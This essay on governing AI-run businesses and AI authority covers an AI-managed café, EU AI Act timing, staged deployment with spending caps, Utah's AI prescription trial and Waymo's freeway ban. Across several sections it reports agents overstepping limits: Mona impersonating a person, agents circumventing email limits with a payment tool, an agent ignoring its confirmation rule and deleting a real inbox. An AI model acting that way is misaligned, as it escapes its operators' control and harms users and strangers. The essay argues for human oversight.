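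People disagree about whether this counts as harm. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, an AI-generated entry in its incident database, states that no direct harm has yet occurred, but classifies the café as an incident because it violated labour rights and harmed an employee's well-being.

Grzelczak agreed to the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona, so he knew who his manager would be. But agreeing to work for an unusual manager is not quite the same as agreeing to be a research subject. Research ethics normally requires that people can leave a study at any time without penalty. A barista who wants to leave this study has to quit, because the study is testing the barista's manager. European data-protection regulators are wary of employees' consent because people who depend on an employer for their wages may not feel free to refuse.

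Andon Labs could make the consent more meaningful by naming a person who can overrule Mona on hours and leave, and by paying a few months' wages to anyone who quits because of the AI. It could also ask the staff for their consent again whenever it replaces the model, since the new one might treat them differently.

The staff should also know how the company will use their records. Andon Labs published a detailed account of the employee Luna dismissed, and used that case and another person's job application to test several models. It is unclear whether either person agreed to this. The company did not name the employee, but colleagues at such a small shop would know who it was.

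### Who answers in law

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. The customer would normally make a legal claim first against the company that runs the café, which The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* identifies as Vectorview AB. Vectorview might then try to recover some of the money from a supplier or from Google, whose model Mona uses, but the customer would not have to work out which of them caused the mistake before making a claim.

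*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, shows how little a company gains by blaming its AI. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the reduction was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

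Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

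The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most AI operators. Tang's review found that neither the platform nor a human had directed the iLands emails. That may be true, and Tang did not use it to deny responsibility. But it would probably be a weak defence if one of the agents had cheated somebody, because people chose to set up the agents and let them write to strangers.

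Companies must also honour many of the agreements their agents make. In California, as in most American states, the law lets electronic agents form a contract even if no human reviewed its terms. If Luna orders too many candles, the supplier can usually insist on payment. For crimes such as deliberate fraud, prosecutors would generally need to show what a human knew or intended, so Andon Labs' knowledge of Mona's first impersonation could matter if the second caused serious harm.

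The law is much less help with small losses. Moffatt could show that relying on a false statement had cost him hundreds of dollars. A supplier who spends ten minutes on confusing emails has a weaker claim and no sensible reason to go to court. American law requires commercial emails to include a way to opt out, which would cover an agent's sales pitches, but the note to Pike was not a sales pitch. In most of these cases it is easy to identify the responsible company but hard to get it to compensate a stranger for wasted time.

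### The EU rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for selecting applicants, evaluating workers or deciding on dismissals as "high-risk". Andon Labs could argue that it built Mona to run a café, not to recruit, but Petersson has said the company wants to see what happens when an AI employs people.

The duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The table shows the legal position in December 2026 under that timetable.

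| Rule | What it requires | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Employers must provide competent human oversight and tell workers and applicants about a high-risk system | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Organisers who use the special procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions need an approved plan and informed consent | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
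| New Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, must compensate people for injuries and certain other harm | For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

Article 50 would require a new Mona that phoned applicants in Stockholm today to make clear that it was an AI. EU law doesn't give Luna's applicants in San Francisco that protection. California's own law against undisclosed bots covers attempts to sell things or influence votes, not job interviews.

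Articles 60 and 61 come closest to a set of rules for live pilots. They let a developer test a high-risk system on real people before releasing it. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority, have qualified people oversee the test, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The developer is liable under the ordinary rules for any damage.

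Participants must first receive a clear explanation of the test's purpose, its expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged.

Andon Café opened before these articles applied, but it would have had trouble meeting them. Daily Sabah reported in May that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. Tuutti reported that the café was still trading in November, so it would already have needed an extension. A three-year trial like Andon Market would not fit within the limit at all. The baristas would also need a way to withdraw without losing their wages.

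For now, organisers have little reason to use the procedure. It mainly lets them test a system without first meeting all the requirements for high-risk AI, and those requirements have been postponed until December 2027. From then on, a company that wants to try out an AI manager will have to choose between meeting the full requirements and running a supervised test.

Even then, the consent rules will protect only some of the people a pilot affects. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. That definition would probably cover a barista whose rota Mona writes, and perhaps an applicant Mona interviews, but it is much less likely to cover a baker who receives three "EMERGENCY" emails or the police officer who opened the sketch.

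## Moving from a pilot to wider deployment

The EU's testing procedure lets an organiser run a supervised trial for up to a year, after which somebody has to decide whether the agent may do more. That decision never came up in most pilots of AI operators, because the agent had nearly all of its authority from the first day. Luna, for example, had a company card, $100,000 and the power to recruit before it had sold anything.

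**Staged deployment** means widening an AI operator's authority step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before.

### One stage at a time

If Andon Labs started the Stockholm café again, it could give Mona only the bread order, a narrow task whose result the baristas can judge by closing time. The company would then cap the possible loss, for example at $150 a day. The cap should be in the payment system, because an agent can forget a limit that appears only in its instructions.

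Before the first order, the company would write down what counts as passing. The standard might be that, over 60 days, Mona wastes no more bread than a barista's orders would have, runs out before two o'clock no more than three times, and never orders twice for the same day.

If Mona passes, the company increases one thing, such as the range of products, the cap or the share of orders that nobody checks. If it increased all three at once and the café started losing money, the company wouldn't know which change to undo. If Mona fails, a barista goes back to ordering the bread until somebody has fixed the cause and Mona has passed the whole test.

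It also has to be possible in practice to take a responsibility back from the AI. Andon Market's staff had no authority to take money, so the shop couldn't have stopped Luna from handling payments without closing. One remedy is for a person to keep doing each job one day a week, so that somebody still has the access and knowledge to take over.

### A rule for when to widen

An owner can turn the decision into a simple sum. Widen only if

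u × L × N ≤ T

Here u is the upper bound on the failure rate per decision, L is the largest loss from one failure, N is the number of decisions the agent will make in the next period, and T is the loss the owner will tolerate in that period. N can also count sites, if u is the failure rate per site.

Suppose an agent places 40 orders a day, no order may exceed $500, and the owner will tolerate losing $2,000 a month to serious mistakes. In the first month, the agent places 1,200 orders with no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 0.25 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the expected loss for another month in the same shop is at most 0.0025 × $500 × 1,200 = $1,500, so the agent may continue there. Adding a second shop with the same order volume would double that to $3,000, which is over the owner's limit, so the expansion has to wait.

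The owner could open the second shop sooner by lowering the cap to $250, which brings the sum back to $1,500. Halving the cap helps as much as doubling the number of quiet orders, and it takes effect immediately.

If nothing goes wrong, the rule soon permits rapid growth. The table assumes that the owner opens every shop the "independent" column allows.

| Quiet months | Quiet orders so far | Shops allowed next if failures are independent | Shops allowed next if all shops fail together |
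|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10,800 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 25,200 | 28 | 6 |

The last column covers failures that hit every shop on the same day, such as a forged invoice that fools the model they all share. Evidence against such a failure is counted in days, however many orders the shops process. If none of twelve shops receives a forged invoice on a given day, the chain has one day of evidence rather than twelve.

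After five months there have been about 150 days without a failure, so the chance of a chain-wide failure could be as high as 2 percent a day. If 28 shops each paid one $500 invoice on such a day, the failure would cost $14,000. At that rate, the expected loss over a 30-day month is 0.02 × $14,000 × 30 = $8,400, more than four times the $2,000 the owner would tolerate. To stay within that limit, the chain must stop at six shops. The permitted number of shops more than doubles each month after the second if failures are independent, but grows by about four every three months if failures are shared, however many shops are already trading.

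Even six shops could lose $3,000 in one afternoon, because the rule limits only an average. The owner therefore also needs to limit how much the whole chain can lose before a person notices. For example, the payment system could cap the shops' combined payments to new suppliers at $2,000 a day, so that a forged invoice would succeed at most four times in a day.

A cap on each order still lets an AI overspend within one shop by repeating orders. In the AutoVend simulation, Kimi K3 placed the same order six times, which would cost $3,000 at $500 an order. A daily or weekly cap would limit total spending.

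A spending cap doesn't limit the harm from a wrongly labelled sandwich or a false statement to a regulator. If an owner can't estimate L, they can't use the rule to justify widening the deployment, and a person should keep approving those decisions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial of AI prescription renewals that puts many of these steps in writing. A chatbot from the company Doctronic can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

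Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, patients renewing a prescription prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

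The agreement reduces the doctors' checks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Later accounts describe the phases differently. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) mentions a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stricter test. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions. If they check only 250 patients in total, very few of those patients may take a blood thinner, one of the riskier drugs on the list. Ten renewals of a drug without a problem would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

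The company also now describes looser checks in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check a 10 percent sample at that stage, not every case.

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the first phase of the trial covers 250 patients. Doctronic must track how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with the AI and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but the agreement sets no minimum for any of these rates. In principle, the phase could end with almost any result, although the state could then demand changes or end the trial.

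### What Utah has found so far

Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate 97 percent of the time.

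The 97 percent agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second doctor gave an opinion only when the first had hesitated. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked some of the renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have objected to a few.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the doctor might also approve the renewal without knowing about it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging evidence about the AI's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the AI missed information the doctors needed. The state has since started an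 independent evaluation.

The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. A doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the doctors together.

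Doctors disagreed with the AI more often when it declined to renew a prescription, judging 31 percent of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all the cases where doctors found it too cautious, its approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 percent. But the doctors' 91 percent agreement rate was measured before any such change, so Doctronic ought to measure agreement again with the new version before reducing doctors' oversight.

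In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the trial to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one. This addresses the concern about current patients but not about what will happen once doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the list of drugs has shrunk since the safety complaints and no longer includes one for irregular heartbeats. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. A defender could reply that phase one is a fairly safe way to collect such data because a doctor can still stop a bad renewal. Bressman's demand seems strongest at the next step,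 when that protection ends.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. After seven months the trial was still in phase one, so the most important check had stayed in place. Meanwhile, Utah widened the programme by approving a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must hand the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

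Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns of "scope creep". In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she observes that approving one use of AI in health care quickly leads to far more AI use than anyone first intended. If earlier approvals serve as precedent for each new pilot, AI systems can gain authority across a whole field even though none of them has passed its test.

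A draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November would limit this. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that an AI could act before a clinician's review, or without one, only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft also lists arrangements that don't count as meaningful review, which include checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it, and approval by an overloaded clinician.

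By that definition, Doctronic's second and third phases contain no meaningful review. The company could pass every phase and still need a temporary agreement to operate. This protects patients from a trial that quietly becomes permanent, but it leaves open what evidence would be enough for the company to operate without such an agreement.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). By the company's own analysis, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

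This is close to the number of miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock called for, and far more than they thought necessary to study injuries. No AI shopkeeper has a comparable record. However, Waymo drove these miles with many versions of its software, and a comparison by an independent body would be more convincing than Waymo's own.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

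The ban is consistent with the safety figures. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle a closed freeway badly, because closed freeways make up a tiny part of 270 million miles. California withdrew only the permission to drive on freeways, which the incidents had put in doubt. It could do this because freeway driving is easy to separate from street driving, and because the decision wasn't Waymo's to make.

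The regulator also acted before anyone was hurt, which is the right time to withdraw authority if a near miss reveals a fault that every car shares. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on most freeway trips, the ban will put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make those trips with human drivers. A regulator that withdraws authority should therefore set a test for restoring it, such as a fixed number of staged closures that the cars must handle correctly.

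### Authority ahead of the evidence

Summer Yue, who works on safety at Meta's superintelligence team, had her AI agent sort a test inbox for weeks without trouble before she gave it her real one. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used for their App Store experiment. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent then lost Yue's original instruction, ignored her requirement to ask for confirmation, and deleted the real inbox. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it, and called the episode a "rookie mistake".

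The weeks of testing showed only how the agent handled the test inbox. A real inbox probably holds far more mail, which would fill the context window sooner and push out older instructions. If so, a longer trial on the same small inbox would not have exposed the fault. Yue could have copied her real mail into the test account, or let the agent sort one folder first.

Yue's approval gate was also only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so it stopped working when the agent forgot it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. Its operating rules should be enforced by permissions that it cannot override. If Yue's email account had let the agent label and archive messages but not delete them, her mail would have been safe even after the agent forgot its instructions.

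Andon Labs moved even faster. In September 2026, it began offering Pion, the platform behind its AI-run businesses, to outsiders, although its boutique and café were both losing money. It said it did this because more experiments are needed.

A good argument for wider deployment is that two businesses are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The waiting list also lets Andon Labs admit customers slowly. But adding businesses will produce more knowledge only if somebody records their failures in the same way and publishes them, including the dull ones. Wider deployment also carries different risks, because an outside owner may not be able to cover losses and wages as Andon Labs does. All the businesses would share a platform, and perhaps a model, so one fault could affect many of them at once.

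Andon Labs could apply the rule to make such experiments safer. Each new business could start with one function and a few hundred dollars, and Andon Labs could limit the number of businesses based on how much they might all lose on the same day. It could also require each owner to keep someone available who can run the business without the agent.

### When to go back a stage

A system that has passed a test may not stay the same. Three kinds of change should send it back at least one stage.

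A change of model is the clearest reason to test again. Claude Opus 4.8 lost far more to fraudulent wholesalers on Vending-Bench 2 than its predecessor had. An owner who switched models without a new test would have kept the old spending limits for a model that was easier to defraud.

New tools can change what an agent can do even if the model stays the same. Bottleneck Labs' agents used a payment tool to get around their email limits. Before adding a tool, an owner should ask what else it makes possible and set a cap on that too.

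An agent that passed its test with friendly customers may still fail with new kinds of customer. In the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, Claudius followed its rules only until more journalists joined. A business that moves from regular customers to the general public should expect some people to lie to its agent, and should test the agent with a few staged attacks first.

Some agents also change themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat each change that a system keeps as a repair that produces a new version, which needs fresh testing, and they want a human to confirm the important changes. By this standard, Skyfall AI's Steve should have had a person approve its new rule about which agent settles disagreements before keeping it.

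Under a strict version of this policy, a shop might never leave its first stage, because AI companies release new models every few months and each one would restart the process. The owner can shorten the repeated pilot by running the new model alongside the old one for a week or two, without letting it act. People would then review only the decisions on which the two differ. Replaying old cases, such as Luna's dismissal decision, also helps, but it won't show what information the new model loses after three months of operation. The spending cap should therefore stay low until the new model has run that long.

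### Should some decisions stay with people?

Staged deployment assumes that enough good evidence can justify the next step. In November 2026, several AI leaders argued in public about whether this is always true. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also quoted past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

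Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he distinguished between an AI that governs society, which he opposes, and one that completes a task such as driving a car. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

For tasks like driving, there is a strong case for using performance to decide whether an AI can work without a human. People can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and requiring a human driver once the evidence shows that an AI is safer would mean more injuries. Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about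 30 percent of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. If an AI could safely remove some of that difficulty, requiring a doctor for every renewal would also lead to more deaths.

Other decisions have no score that everybody accepts. When employees' interests conflict with those of the business, for example, no number of trials can show how often a manager should side with each. A dismissed employee may also want an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise, and evidence that an AI makes fewer mistakes doesn't address that.

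Utah has not settled on a long-term model for medical AI. Its slides for the medical board list several, including one in which the AI always works under a doctor's oversight and another in which it earns something like a medical licence through training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement. The second model is attractive because human doctors gain their authority in much the same way. But a residency tests one doctor, while a licensed AI would treat thousands of patients at once with the same weaknesses.

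People should keep the decision to widen or withdraw the AI's authority, even if performance settles everything else. Each stage is a reasonable risk only because somebody can reverse it, as California did with the freeways. An agent that could raise its own spending cap, approve its own test results or refuse to hand back control would remove that protection, and its good record up to then would no longer limit how much it could lose.
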